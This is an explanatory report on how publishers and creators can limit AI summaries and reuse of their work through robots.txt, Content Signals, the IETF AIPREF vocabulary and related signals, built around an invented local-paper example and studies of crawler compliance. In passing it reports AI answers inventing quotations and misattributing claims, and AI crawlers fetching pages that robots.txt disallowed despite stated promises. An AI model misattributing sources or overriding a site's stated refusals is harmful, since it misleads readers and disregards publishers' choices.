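# Publishers' and creators' controls over AI summaries and rewrites of their work

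## What happens to a published page inside an AI product?

AI search engines, chat assistants, browsers and phones now summarise and translate work that other people published, and use it to answer questions. The sources of this work are news outlets, authors, video makers and anyone who runs a website. They can permit the practice, refuse it or attach conditions through files that name unwanted robots, technical blocks, licences, deals with platforms, and law. These source-side controls govern the transformation, meaning the summary, paraphrase, new headline, translation, dubbing or answer that an AI product makes from a source's work.

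For publishers, the financial risk is mostly lost traffic. According to *Consultation* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the country's competition regulator, a sample of news and press publishers got 37% of their online referrals from Google Search, more than from all other third-party sites combined. Readers can also be misled, because a newspaper's name beside an answer makes the answer look reliable even if the newspaper never printed anything of the kind. How much a control can help with either problem depends largely on where it acts in the process that turns a page into an answer.

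### From the newsroom to the answer

In an invented article, a local paper called the *Gazette* reports that councillors voted 7 to 5 to close the town swimming pool in March unless a survey finds that builders can mend the roof for under £400,000. The reporter quotes the council leader: "Nobody on this council wants to close a pool."

Google first copies the article using its main crawler, Googlebot. A crawler is a program that fetches pages in bulk. Google uses the copy for ordinary search results, AI features inside search, products outside search such as the Gemini assistant, and the development of the models behind them. A publisher that blocks Googlebot therefore also loses its normal place in search, and the CMA concluded that publishers have no realistic option but to let it crawl their pages.

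A well-behaved crawler first checks the top level of a site for a file called robots.txt, which lists the paths that each named crawler may or may not fetch. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, and *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, made it a formal internet standard in 2022. If two rules conflict, the crawler follows the one with the longer, more specific path. A crawler that finds no rules under its own name follows the group marked with an asterisk, and if the site has no such file, it may fetch anything. Compliance is voluntary. The standard describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and that "are not a form of access authorization". Google states that its common crawlers always respect the file on automatic crawls, but crawlers supply their own names, and a program that gives a false name or ignores the file can fetch the page just as a browser would. To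 block such programs, a site needs a password or a block on its server. Listing a private folder in robots.txt reveals its location, because anyone can read the file.

Google then indexes the copy, which means processing it and storing it in the database behind its search results. The article can now appear in an AI Overview, the generated answer that Google places above the ordinary results, if it meets the conditions in Google's guide for site owners. Besides being indexed, the page must be eligible for a snippet (the short extract under a search result), and the site must be included in AI features in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners.

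Then a reader types "is the pool closing?" The model generates a batch of related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a weedy lawn leads to searches for herbicides, chemical-free methods and prevention. The pool question might lead to searches for the repair bill or other pools nearby, so the *Gazette* can end up supporting an answer to a question its reporter never had in mind. Google's normal ranking systems choose the pages, and the AI system takes the relevant information from each. Google tells site owners they don't need to cut articles into small chunks, since its systems can find the relevant part of a long page. This also means the AI system may use the paragraph about the vote without the one about the survey.

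The retrieved text then enters the model's input alongside the reader's question, and the model generates an answer from both. This is called grounding, and it happens at inference time, when a finished model produces output for a user. Grounding makes the answer more likely to be accurate but doesn't guarantee it, because the model writes new sentences and can put quotation marks around words that the council leader never spoke. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, which accompany an order the regulator imposed on Google in June 2026, acknowledge that such features "cannot always be completely accurate".

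Last, Google displays the answer with links. *AI features and your website*, an older Google guide, explains that the company's models identify further supporting pages while they are still generating the response, so a link beside a sentence is weak evidence that the sentence came from that page. The guide also warns that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, may use different models and show different links.

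The copy may also be out of date. In an interview covered by Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Gary Illyes Interviewed On AI Search, Content & SEO* (2025), Illyes said that Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews all rely on Google's search index and that Gemini does not fetch pages live. If the *Gazette* corrects its article at noon, the answer can keep repeating the mistake until Googlebot crawls the page again. Google says the gap between crawls ranges from several days to several months, though it is presumably closer to several days for a busy news site.

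### Three routes that skip the index

When a reader pastes the article's address into ChatGPT and asks for a summary, OpenAI sends a user-triggered fetcher, a program that requests a page in response to a particular person's question. OpenAI states in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to these visits because a user initiated them. PPC Land reported that the company had dropped wording to the contrary in December 2025. Google says its own fetchers of this type "generally ignore robots.txt rules". People disagree about whether a source's refusal should bind a reader's own request. The *Gazette* can still block these fetchers, because they have to request the page from its server and both companies publish the network addresses their fetchers use.

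It has no such option when a reader opens the article normally and presses a "summarise" button in the browser or on the phone, because the text is already on the device. The *Gazette*'s server has sent the page to a reader, possibly a paying subscriber, and need not receive a second request. Browser agents, which carry out tasks for a user inside a browser, can work in much the same way. Google says they analyse screenshots, the page's underlying structure and its accessibility tree, the description of the page that a browser prepares for screen readers. A publisher who removed the accessibility information to hinder agents would also shut out blind readers.

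Finally, a model can answer without fetching any page. If somebody asks about the pool two years later and the assistant runs no search, the model answers from what it retained from training. The system has no retrieved article to link to, so any credit it gives is generated text. That credit is hard to check afterwards because it is technically difficult to connect a model's output with particular items in its training data (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026, *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*).

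### Training, fine-tuning and grounding

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning adjusts them further for a narrower purpose, such as adapting a general model to answer search queries. Grounding does not change the parameters. Google's documentation, as Search Engine Journal quoted it, describes grounding as giving the model content from the search index "at prompt time". The model receives the article along with the question and uses it only for that answer.

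Because these are separate operations, AI companies offer separate refusals. Suppose the *Gazette* publishes this robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for training data, so by blocking it the *Gazette* has asked OpenAI not to train on its articles. But ChatGPT's search answers depend on a different crawler, OAI-SearchBot, which the file doesn't name. The asterisk rule for unnamed crawlers therefore applies, and ChatGPT may still summarise the *Gazette*. OpenAI describes the two settings as independent, so a site that blocks only OAI-SearchBot disappears from search answers, except perhaps as a navigational link, but remains available for training. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that about 13% of 668,523 websites sampled in September 2026 had rules for AI crawlers.

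Google divides its controls differently. A setting in Search Console removes a site from AI answers in search, both as a link and as grounding. It became available worldwide around the start of September, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). Google's help page states that this setting "doesn't affect AI training". To refuse some of that training, a site must disallow a separate name in robots.txt, Google-Extended, which also controls grounding in the Gemini assistant but not in AI Overviews. A site must therefore use both controls to refuse all grounding. The CMA found that publishers were unsure what Google-Extended covered.

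The refusals also differ in what they can undo. Google expects its Search Console setting to take effect within a few days. A refusal of training applies only to future training. The CMA does not require Google to remove material that is already in its models, and Hutiri and colleagues consider an opt-out (a rule that allows use unless the source refuses) ineffective once a model has been trained on the work. They add that developers may train later models on the output of earlier ones, and then nobody can trace whose work it was.

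Fine-tuning might blur the separation between training and grounding. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, told the CMA that Google could fine-tune so often that it "effectively replicates grounding", as Press Gazette reported. DMG was describing a future risk. A model fine-tuned overnight on the *Gazette*'s latest edition could answer the pool question without retrieving the article, so the paper's refusal of grounding would have little effect. Google objected that a control over fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost traffic and could harm its ability to rank pages. The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), nonetheless accepts that publishers need protection against this workaround and counts fine-tuning as part of training. That seems right, because otherwise the effect of a publisher's choice would depend on which engineering method Google used.

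### Where a source can act

A source can intervene at four points: access to the page, use of the page, display of the output, and redress afterwards.

Access is the only control that a source can enforce with its own equipment. The *Gazette* can put the article behind a login or configure its server to reject known fetchers. It can also use robots.txt to ask fetchers to stay away, but they can ignore the request. Access controls can stop a program from getting the page, but they can't allow some uses and block others unless the company sends a different program for each purpose. OpenAI largely does this, while Google collects pages for many purposes at once.

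Controls over use apply once the AI company has the text. They include opt-outs, such as Google-Extended and the Search Console setting, and licences that allow search answers but forbid training. Hutiri and colleagues go much further, proposing that AI systems refuse by default and check at each request whether the rights holder's conditions permit it. All such controls depend on the AI company to apply them, and they cover only the source's own copy. If another outlet has rewritten the pool story, the AI's answer can draw on that rewrite.

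Display covers how much of the article appears, whether the answer names the *Gazette*, and whether a reader can click through. Some signals finer than robots.txt limit the length of extracts, but a source has few ways to make a company give credit. Regulation can require credit, as the British order of June 2026 does. By 3 December 2026, Google must take reasonable steps to attribute material clearly and accurately in its AI search features, with a clear way to reach the original.

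Redress means a complaint, a correction or a lawsuit. According to the CMA's summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), the same order obliges Google to explain how publishers can flag inaccurate or missing attribution. The CMA saw no convincing case for a bespoke complaints mechanism for now. Because the product generates answers for individual users, the *Gazette* may never learn of a bad one unless a reader sends it in.

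### What can go wrong

| Harm | Example from the pool story | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or altered quotation | The answer has the council leader saying "We must close this pool" and cites the *Gazette* | Misattribution |
| Claim the article does not make | The answer cites the *Gazette* for a claim that the roof has already collapsed | Misattribution |
| Wrong outlet | The answer credits the *Herald* with the *Gazette*'s report | Misattribution, with an economic cost |
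| No credit | The answer gives the 7–5 vote, which only the *Gazette* reported, and names no source | Misattribution, with an economic cost |
| Loss of context | The answer cites the *Gazette* for the March closure and omits the survey | Misattribution if it changes what the paper appears to have reported |
| Lost visits | The answer is correct and links to the *Gazette*, and the reader does not click | Economic |

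Misattribution means crediting a source with something it did not say, crediting the wrong source, or using a source without credit. Loss of context is harder to classify. A summary could take every word about the March closure from the article and still leave readers thinking that the *Gazette* had reported a settled decision. Many omissions, such as leaving out the vote count, don't mislead readers in this way, so an omission should count as misattribution only if it changes what the source seems to have claimed.

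Lost visits are a separate problem, which more accurate AI answers would not fix and may well make worse. The law firm Steptoe describes ordinary search as a rough exchange, in which publishers allow crawling and Google sends readers back. When an AI answer settles the question, the reader may have no reason to click even a prominent link. Opting out does not by itself bring those readers back. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says that sites that opt out will get no traffic from its AI search features, so the *Gazette* would give up the few clicks that the answer did send, in the hope that more people scroll down to the ordinary results.

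## What can a source say in machine-readable signals?

A preference signal is a machine-readable statement of what a source wants. It blocks nothing by itself, so it helps only if the source can express its wishes and AI companies follow them. Suppose the *Gazette* wants search engines to list its articles and show verbatim snippets. It doesn't want AI summaries, but it would like AI products to translate its articles because many people in the town read Polish more easily than English. Most of the available vocabularies can't express all of these wishes.

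### robots.txt and the failure of ACAP

A robots.txt file deals only with fetching, and has no terms for summaries, snippets or translation. The closest the *Gazette* can get is to turn away particular crawlers:

```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

If a newspaper blocks OpenAI's search crawler, ChatGPT search can't summarise its articles but also has little to list in its results. Blocking Googlebot creates the same problem on a larger scale. Lists of crawler names also go out of date. When a company launches a crawler under a new name, the asterisk rule, which covers crawlers not listed by name, lets it in until someone at the newspaper notices.

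Publishers were complaining about this bluntness long before generative AI. In October 2006, the World Association of Newspapers, the European Publishers Council and the International Publishers Association launched the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP) to express finer permissions than "include" and "exclude". They finished the first version in November 2007. Four months later, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said that it did not fit the way Google's systems operated, and Google, Yahoo and MSN all stayed with robots.txt. Exalead was the only search engine that promised to adopt ACAP, and it later stopped offering public search.

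### Signals that mention AI

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for a large number of sites, announced Content Signals in September 2025. They add a line to robots.txt with up to three settings. The "search" setting covers building an index and showing links with short excerpts, and excludes AI-generated summaries. The "ai-input" setting covers feeding a page to a model at inference time, including for grounding, and "ai-train" covers training and fine-tuning. The *Gazette* would write:

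```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no
Allow: /
```

With this line the paper can ask for a search listing and refuse summaries, even where one crawler collects pages for both. It has left out "ai-train", so it has expressed no preference about training. But by setting "ai-input=no", the paper also refuses AI translations, such as the Polish version, because an AI product must feed an article to a model to translate it.

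Keller argues in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) that Content Signals could become the standard by default, because Cloudflare can combine the signal with blocking and payment on its own network. Cloudflare lets anyone use the vocabulary freely, but it alone controls what the terms mean. Keller is the policy director of the think tank Open Future and co-edits a competing vocabulary, so he has a stake in this. But he seems right about Cloudflare's influence, since RSL, a licensing format, first borrowed its terms from his draft and later switched to Cloudflare's.

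The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) has a different origin. European copyright law permits text and data mining of works that are lawfully accessible unless the rights holder reserves the right, and TDMRep is a way to write that reservation. A site can put it in a small file, in the headers its server sends with each page, in the page itself or in a file's metadata. The small file might read:

```
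[{ "location": "/", "tdm-reservation": 1 }]
```

In TDMRep, a value of 1 reserves the right to text and data mining, and 0 does not. Keller notes that TDMRep predates generative AI and is the only vocabulary in his comparison without a category for AI training. It also has no category for summaries. Whether an AI summary counts as text and data mining is a legal question, and on a broad reading the same reservation might also cover the search indexing that the *Gazette* wants.

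A TDMRep reservation can link to a fuller policy, which the publisher may write in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a general language for permissions and prohibitions. ODRL has separate terms for indexing, summarising and translating, so a policy could in principle come close to expressing what the *Gazette* wants. Crawlers would then have to fetch and interpret each site's policy. ACAP's custodians also based its second version on ODRL in 2011, and search engines did not adopt that version either.

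All these signals belong to a website, and they do nothing for a photograph once somebody has copied it elsewhere. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) therefore develops signed metadata that travels inside a media file and records where it came from. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) maintains a set of usage statements that can go into this metadata. They cover data mining, AI inference, AI training and generative AI training, and the creator can mark each as allowed, not allowed or constrained. To keep its photograph of the pool out of AI answers, the *Gazette* would include:

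```
"cawg.ai_inference": { "use": "notAllowed" }
```

Inference here means any use of the file as input to a trained model, so the paper would also be refusing a tool that describes the photograph to a blind reader. It could choose "constrained" and add a written explanation, but a program would then have to interpret it. There is no entry for search.

The ai.txt proposal, from Li and colleagues in 2025, is much closer to what the *Gazette* needs. (An unrelated file of the same name, from the company Spawning, has been defunct since 2025.) According to Hutiri and colleagues, the proposal lets a site set rules for individual actions, such as clip, describe, rephrase, transcribe and translate. The *Gazette* would refuse "rephrase" and allow "translate". There is still some doubt about the boundaries between actions. An AI product could build a summary entirely from sentences in the article,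 and its maker could argue that it had clipped the article without rephrasing it.

### The IETF tries to agree on one vocabulary

A publisher could use several of these formats at once, but AI companies would have to read them all and decide how the terms relate. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that published the formal version of robots.txt, has been trying to settle on a common vocabulary. The effort grew out of a September 2024 workshop, summarised in *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026). In January 2025 the IETF set up the AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group, chaired by Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan. The group was due to deliver a vocabulary and a way of attaching it to web content by August 2025, when the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect.

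The group started from a proposal by Open Future that covered training and other text and data mining. Publishers wanted to add a category for inference, chiefly to refuse summaries that replace a visit to their site. AI developers opposed this. So did some advocates for readers and researchers, who feared that site owners would gain more control over public material than copyright gives them. Open Future (2026) calls the two positions at a July 2025 meeting in London "irreconcilable". Even so, people left the meeting thinking that agreement was close, and the editors kept a broad inference category in the next draft, but it was gone by September.

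The chairs issued a last call on that draft, which is the period in which a working group raises final objections before a document moves towards publication. The last call ran from 5 to 18 September 2025. The draft had a catch-all category for "automated processing", and categories for AI training, generative AI training and search.

On the group's mailing list, Chris Needham of the BBC objected that the draft vocabulary did not meet publishers' needs because it had no category for grounding, the use that worried them most (Needham, 2025, *Re: WG Last Call*). He pointed to BBC research in which AI answers introduced errors and biases that were absent from the original articles. He thought the search category made the problem worse because it covered applications that direct users to a page, which an AI answer with links arguably does. Publishers can't realistically refuse search, so they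 would have ended up permitting the answers too. The draft excluded "parts of applications" that produce summaries, but Needham doubted that this would help when search engines produce summaries themselves.

Eric Rescorla, an internet engineer, thought the scheme was heading in the wrong direction. In a message that Nottingham (2025) quotes in full in another *Re: WG Last Call* message, he imagines an AI company that collects the usual enormous body of text but trains on only a small part of it, and whose system looks up the rest when it needs to answer a question. For a website, nothing would change, since the company would still be using its work to generate new text, but most of that use would no longer count as training. Rescorla proposed to classify uses by their effect, on a range from indexing, which steers people to a page, to substitution, which gives them something to use instead.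 Summaries fall somewhere in between. He pointed out that search engines were already producing substitutes before generative AI, in the fact boxes beside their results, and that many sites disliked those too.

The last call failed. *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), an IETF update on the group's work, concludes that AI is a technique and that preferences should concern purposes. It compares asking whether a program may use AI on a page to asking whether it may use Python. This argument is persuasive for tasks such as ranking, where a publisher has little reason to care which method a search engine uses. It is less persuasive for summaries, where publishers object to AI because it can rewrite their work cheaply and at enormous scale.

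Agreement was even harder because some participants feared that a voluntary vocabulary would become binding in Europe and then spread. In July 2025 the European Commission had published a code of practice whose signatories promise to follow robots.txt and "any subsequent version" that meets certain conditions. Keller replies that the vocabulary isn't a new version of robots.txt, but the fear gave people a reason to resist any broad category.

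### Why search and AI output were hard to separate

After a meeting in Zürich, the editors tried defining categories by what a system shows people, according to Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026). "AI Output" meant using a work in an AI-based system to generate output for the system's clients. "Search" was a special case of AI Output in which the output had to link to the source and could represent the work only through verbatim excerpts. A publisher could refuse AI Output but still allow Search.

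This would have been nearly ideal for the *Gazette*, apart from translation. But search companies use AI throughout the process of producing a list of links, and some told the group that they also train models for it. Keller reports that AI developers with search engines considered it infeasible to offer even traditional search for a site that had refused AI-related uses. The definition of Search therefore had to allow these uses of AI without also allowing AI-written answers.

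The verbatim rule did that, but it also ruled out translated headlines in a list of results and allowed long exact excerpts that leave the reader with no need to click. Because the clients in the definition of AI Output could be other programs, participants also asked what happens when one AI agent passes a page to another. It was unclear how the company running the second agent would learn of the publisher's preference, let alone follow it.

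The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account of the November meeting in Montreal, describes the group as "back to square one". Participants agreed to stop treating Search as a kind of AI Output, but they couldn't agree on the catch-all category. Some wanted it as protection against unforeseen uses, while others objected that a category that broad would also cover screen readers, captions and other beneficial tools. In December, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) dropped both AI Output and the catch-all. That left only search and the production of foundation models (large general-purpose models), so a publisher could no longer refuse summaries directly.

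The disagreement resumed in April 2026. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), supporters of a grounding category said that AI answers were cutting referrals to small publishers and damaging their reputations. One example was the "Frankenstein recipe", an unreliable recipe that appears under a publisher's name. Another participant objected that controlling how people use information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. The group also discussed letting publishers permit generative features on condition that the answer gives proper attribution and links. Of everything discussed, this comes closest to a direct remedy for misattribution, because a publisher could ask for credit without opting out of AI answers.

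Participants at the same meeting voted 75% to 25% to remove the word "verbatim" from the search category so that search engines could translate snippets or read them aloud. Some warned that the group would then need to explain how a minor change differs from a summary.

### What version 08 lets a publisher say

Keller and Thomson (2026) published version 08 under the same title in September. It restores a category for inference, so there are now three:

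| Category and label | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Training (`train-ai`) | "Using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model" | Training models exclusively for non-generative tasks, such as classification |
| AI Use (`ai-use`) | Using a work as input to a generative AI model | Works that the user provides directly, and anything that counts as AI Training |
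| Search (`search`) | Using a work in an application whose primary purpose is to select works and direct users to them. Each result must link to the original location, and excerpts must help users judge its relevance | Generating summaries |

A publisher can answer `y` or `n` for each category. If it gives no answer, its preference is "unknown", and the editors take no position on what an AI company should do then. Needham asked for "unknown" in the last call because "no preference" sounded as if the publisher did not mind. If two statements about the same work conflict, the more restrictive one normally applies, though a contract may override either. A hosting site's blanket refusal could therefore override a photographer's permission for AI use.

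Search has priority over the other categories. If the *Gazette* allows search and refuses AI training, a search engine may still train models on its articles, as long as it uses the models and their output only for search as defined. This rule settles the search companies' objection, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company has used a model only for search.

The definition of AI Use is something of a retreat. The group spent a year trying to describe purposes, but the category it now has depends on a technique, namely whether a work goes into a generative model. The definition covers Rescorla's imaginary company, since a publisher can now refuse both training and lookup. It does not cover his older example of the fact box if a company produces the box with a conventional program.

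Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose ways to attach the preferences to web content, including through robots.txt. The *Gazette*'s file would be:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: search=y, ai-use=n
```

This lets search engines list the paper's articles but refuses summaries. Snippets should be excerpts, though the paper can no longer require them to be verbatim. The Search category also lets a search engine translate a headline or snippet into Polish. But when an assistant retrieves the whole article and translates it with a generative model, that counts as AI Use, which the paper has refused in its file. Changing `ai-use` to `y` to permit the translation would also permit summaries. The category doesn't cover a reader who pastes the text into the assistant, and the group has yet to decide whether it covers pasting the address.

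Small mistakes can also void the preference. One capital letter in a label makes the whole line unreadable, so a publisher who writes `Search=y, ai-use=n` loses both the permission and the refusal. Someone used to Cloudflare's format might write `ai-use=no`, but AIPREF accepts only `y` and `n`, so the result is again "unknown".

The *Gazette*'s wishes fare as follows in each vocabulary:

| Vocabulary | Search listing | Word-for-word snippets only | No AI summaries | Translation of whole articles |
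|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Yes | No | Only if the company uses a separate crawler for them | No |
| Content Signals | Yes | Short excerpts, with no explicit rule on wording | Yes | Not if it refuses summaries |
| TDMRep without a linked policy | No | No | Only as part of a general reservation, if the law covers it | No |
| CAWG statements | No | No | Yes, for the media file | Not if it refuses summaries |
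| ai.txt | Yes | Perhaps, through "clip" | Yes, through "rephrase" | Yes |
| AIPREF version 08 | Yes | Excerpts, which a search engine may translate | Yes | Not if it refuses summaries |

Version 08 is still a working draft. Keller and Thomson warn that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS", and it expires in March 2027 unless they replace it. When the last call failed, the IETF moved the deadline for both documents from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the group's history page, *AI Preferences (aipref)*. The minutes of the November 2025 meeting in the IETF archive describe the new date as "still in question", and the group missed that deadline. At the end of August 2026, participants were debating what it means for a user to provide a work directly. According to the IETF mailing list, they met again in October, and in early November Nottingham asked for proposals on unresolved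 issues and polled members about a meeting in February 2027.

### How fine should the signals be?

Hutiri and colleagues would regard even ai.txt as too coarse. All five work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns a major record label, and most of their examples come from music. A song may have several singers, a songwriter, a producer and a sample from someone else's recording, and each contributor may want something different. Musicians also care about imitations of their voice or style, which copyright often doesn't cover. Musicians may accept one use and hate another, so a single yes or no for every use makes them either give up all control or miss uses they would have welcomed.

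Their alternative is a registry of conditions that an AI system checks each time a user makes a request. One program identifies the works and people the user has named and what the user wants done with them, and a second looks up the conditions. In their example, a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. The registry shows that Grimes permits the use of her voice with a user's own original material. The song is somebody else's, so the system refuses and suggests a change. The *Gazette* could use such a registry to permit translation and refuse summaries.

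The paper describes a design and walks through how it would work, but does not test a working system. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that rights holders may disagree, that nobody has settled who would run the registry, and that users may try to trick it. They also consider the method infeasible for generic requests, which name no particular work or artist. "Is the pool closing?" is a generic request. News may still be easier to handle than music, because a grounded system can identify the pages it has retrieved and could check their conditions before writing the answer. But it would have to check every page used for every answer, including pages from publishers who have never heard of the registry.

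The usual reply is that people don't use complicated controls. At the November 2025 meeting, a participant recalled GEOPRIV, an earlier IETF group that worked on privacy preferences for location data. It tried to define very specific preferences, which were not widely deployed. This is a single remark in an AI-generated summary, and it doesn't establish that the specificity limited deployment. The ACAP standard failed when search engines declined to read it, whatever publishers thought of its complexity, so it supports the reply less than it seems to.

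The working group's own experience provides better support. Its members spent more than a year on a handful of categories without agreeing on what "search" means, and each new distinction would need a definition that engineers at competing companies interpret the same way. Keller therefore prefers a few terms that work across different systems to a complete list. A small-scale blogger at the November meeting liked the proposed search category, with its verbatim excerpts, because he could explain it to other creators.

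Coarse signals also have disadvantages, mainly for publishers. The same blogger argued that a company that bundles search with AI summaries benefits when a site can't accept one without the other. A new distinction is probably worth adding if many sources would allow one use but not the other. The distinction between translation and summary looks like a good candidate, because a translation tries to preserve everything the *Gazette* reported, while a summary has to discard most of it. Version 08 already treats the two differently in search results. Permission on condition of credit and a link is another candidate, because version 08 requires a link in search results but gives a publisher no way to ask for one in an AI answer.

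## Who sets these signals, and do AI products obey them?

For most website owners, a shop system, a web host or a content delivery network such as Cloudflare generates the robots.txt file, and can add a refusal of AI to thousands of sites in a single update. Such a refusal may therefore be the decision of a software firm rather than of the people who created the work.

### Whose refusal is it?

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) looked for refusals of AI training on 3,445,751 websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The list of sites came mainly from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many AI developers train on. In October 2026, 45,837 of the sites, or 1.3%, refused training. Nearly all did so by blocking AI crawlers by name in robots.txt or adding a Content Signals line with `ai-train=no`.

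To work out who had written each refusal, Lawenda compared the files with the platforms' templates. Lawenda counted a match as the platform's default if the template includes the refusal from the start, and counted it separately if the refusal appears only after the owner turns on a setting.

Platform defaults accounted for 78% of refusals on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Nearly all the Czech and Slovak defaults came from one shop system, Shoptet. Lawenda checked archived files from 25 Shoptet shops and found that the line `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` appeared on 23 of them between August and mid-September 2026. It is unlikely that so many shopkeepers made this choice individually within the same few weeks. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech refusal rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%.

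These lists have a gap. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler rarely gets onto a list made from its archive. Lawenda therefore also drew 10,000 domains at random from the official Slovak register. Of the 7,787 that responded, 335 (4.3%) refused training:

| Who wrote the refusal | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A platform or host, by default | 101 | 30% |
| Cloudflare, after the owner turned on a setting | 47 | 14% |
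| Unclear: several sites have an identical file, perhaps from a plugin or a copied list | 31 | 9% |
| Apparently the owner: no other site has the same file | 156 | 47% |

Even the last row probably overstates the owners' role. On the larger lists, 43% of such files looked software-generated. If the same is true of the Slovak sample, owners wrote only about a quarter of the refusals themselves.

The Polish shop system IdoSell blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant changes the setting, and 95% of its shops carried the block. Shoptet's signal appeared on 60% to 67% of its shops in its main markets. Few owners refuse AI crawlers when they have to turn the setting on themselves. In each of the five countries, at most 2.1% of the sites behind Cloudflare used its ready-made robots.txt, and 0.19% of live Squarespace sites used that website builder's AI setting. This low uptake doesn't show that owners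 are indifferent to AI training, since some may never have seen the setting and those who agree with a default have no reason to change it. Lawenda did not survey the owners.

Shoptet's default allows search, disallows AI training and leaves AI answers unset. A potter who keeps it has therefore expressed no preference about assistants that summarise her product pages, even if she has heard that her shop "blocks AI". On the Czech list, 93% of refusals covered training only.

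An AI company could argue that it need not respect a preference that nobody chose. Lawenda points out that earlier privacy signals, such as Do Not Track, worked only if the companies receiving them accepted them as the user's own choice. It is still unclear under European copyright law whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's decision, although a German appeal court has attributed an image agency's refusal to the photographer. Platforms could remove most of the doubt by asking each owner at sign-up, as Cloudflare began doing with new domains in July 2025, because a recorded answer would be much harder to dismiss than template text.

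### Creators who don't run the site

Even when a site's owner chooses a setting deliberately, the creator may not agree with it. The *Gazette*'s reporters, columnists and freelance photographers depend on one robots.txt file, which the paper's management or its web host controls. If a photographer wants to keep her pictures out of AI answers and the paper wants the traffic, the file records only the paper's preference. She can put her refusal in the image's metadata, but an AI company would have to check the metadata to find it.

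Likewise, when a platform writes no refusal, its users' work stays open to AI crawlers without anyone having decided that it should. In a survey of 203 visual artists, which Patringenaru describes in a University of California article, 96% wanted access to a tool that could deter AI crawlers, and 60% had cut back on how much work they shared online. These artists are not the same people as the Squarespace customers in Lawenda's data, but the contrast with 0.19% uptake suggests that an optional setting is a poor measure of what creators want.

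### What AI companies promise

AI companies generally promise to follow robots.txt when they collect pages in bulk, but they disagree about whether to follow it when a user triggers the fetch. The table gives the companies' stated policies, some as reported in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) and *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues). The entries for Microsoft, Perplexity and Meta date from 2025.

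| Company | Bot | Job | Stated policy on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | Training | Follows it |
| OpenAI | OAI-SearchBot | Search index | Follows it |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Users' requests | Rules "may not apply" |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Training | Follows it |
| Anthropic | Claude-SearchBot | Search index | Follows it |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Users' requests | Follows it, with no exemption |
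| Google | Googlebot | Search, AI features and model development | Follows it |
| Google | User-triggered fetchers | Users' requests | "Generally ignore" it |
| Microsoft | Bingbot | Search and Copilot | Follows it |
| Perplexity | PerplexityBot | Search index | Follows it |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Users' requests | Does not follow it |
| Apple | Applebot | Search | Follows it. A separate name, Applebot-Extended, refuses training only |
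| Meta | FacebookBot | Probably AI data collection | Follows it |

As PPC Land explains, a site that disallows both of OpenAI's user agents, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User, loses its place in ChatGPT's search results, but OpenAI may still visit the site when a user's request triggers it.

### What the bots do

The oldest results are also the most favorable to the AI companies. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), Liu, Luo and colleagues ran their own websites and recorded which AI crawlers obeyed robots.txt. Seven did: Amazonbot, Applebot, Common Crawl's CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and Meta-ExternalAgent. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but ignored it. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products also obeyed, but Meta's used different crawler names from the one in its documentation, so a site that blocked only the documented name might not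 have blocked it. Of 23 third-party assistant crawlers from smaller operators, 20 never requested the file and only one both fetched and obeyed it.

ChatGPT's behaviour may then have changed, since later researchers saw something different. Cui and colleagues chose five websites that publish unique, real-time information and disallow AI bots, and found that ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot had both obtained this information. They also set up their own server, which recorded ChatGPT-User fetching addresses that robots.txt disallowed. These records are good evidence against ChatGPT-User. The evidence against PerplexityBot is weaker, since fresh information can reach an AI product through another company's search index. At the time, OpenAI's documentation still promised that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, so these visits broke that promise. The company has since withdrawn it.

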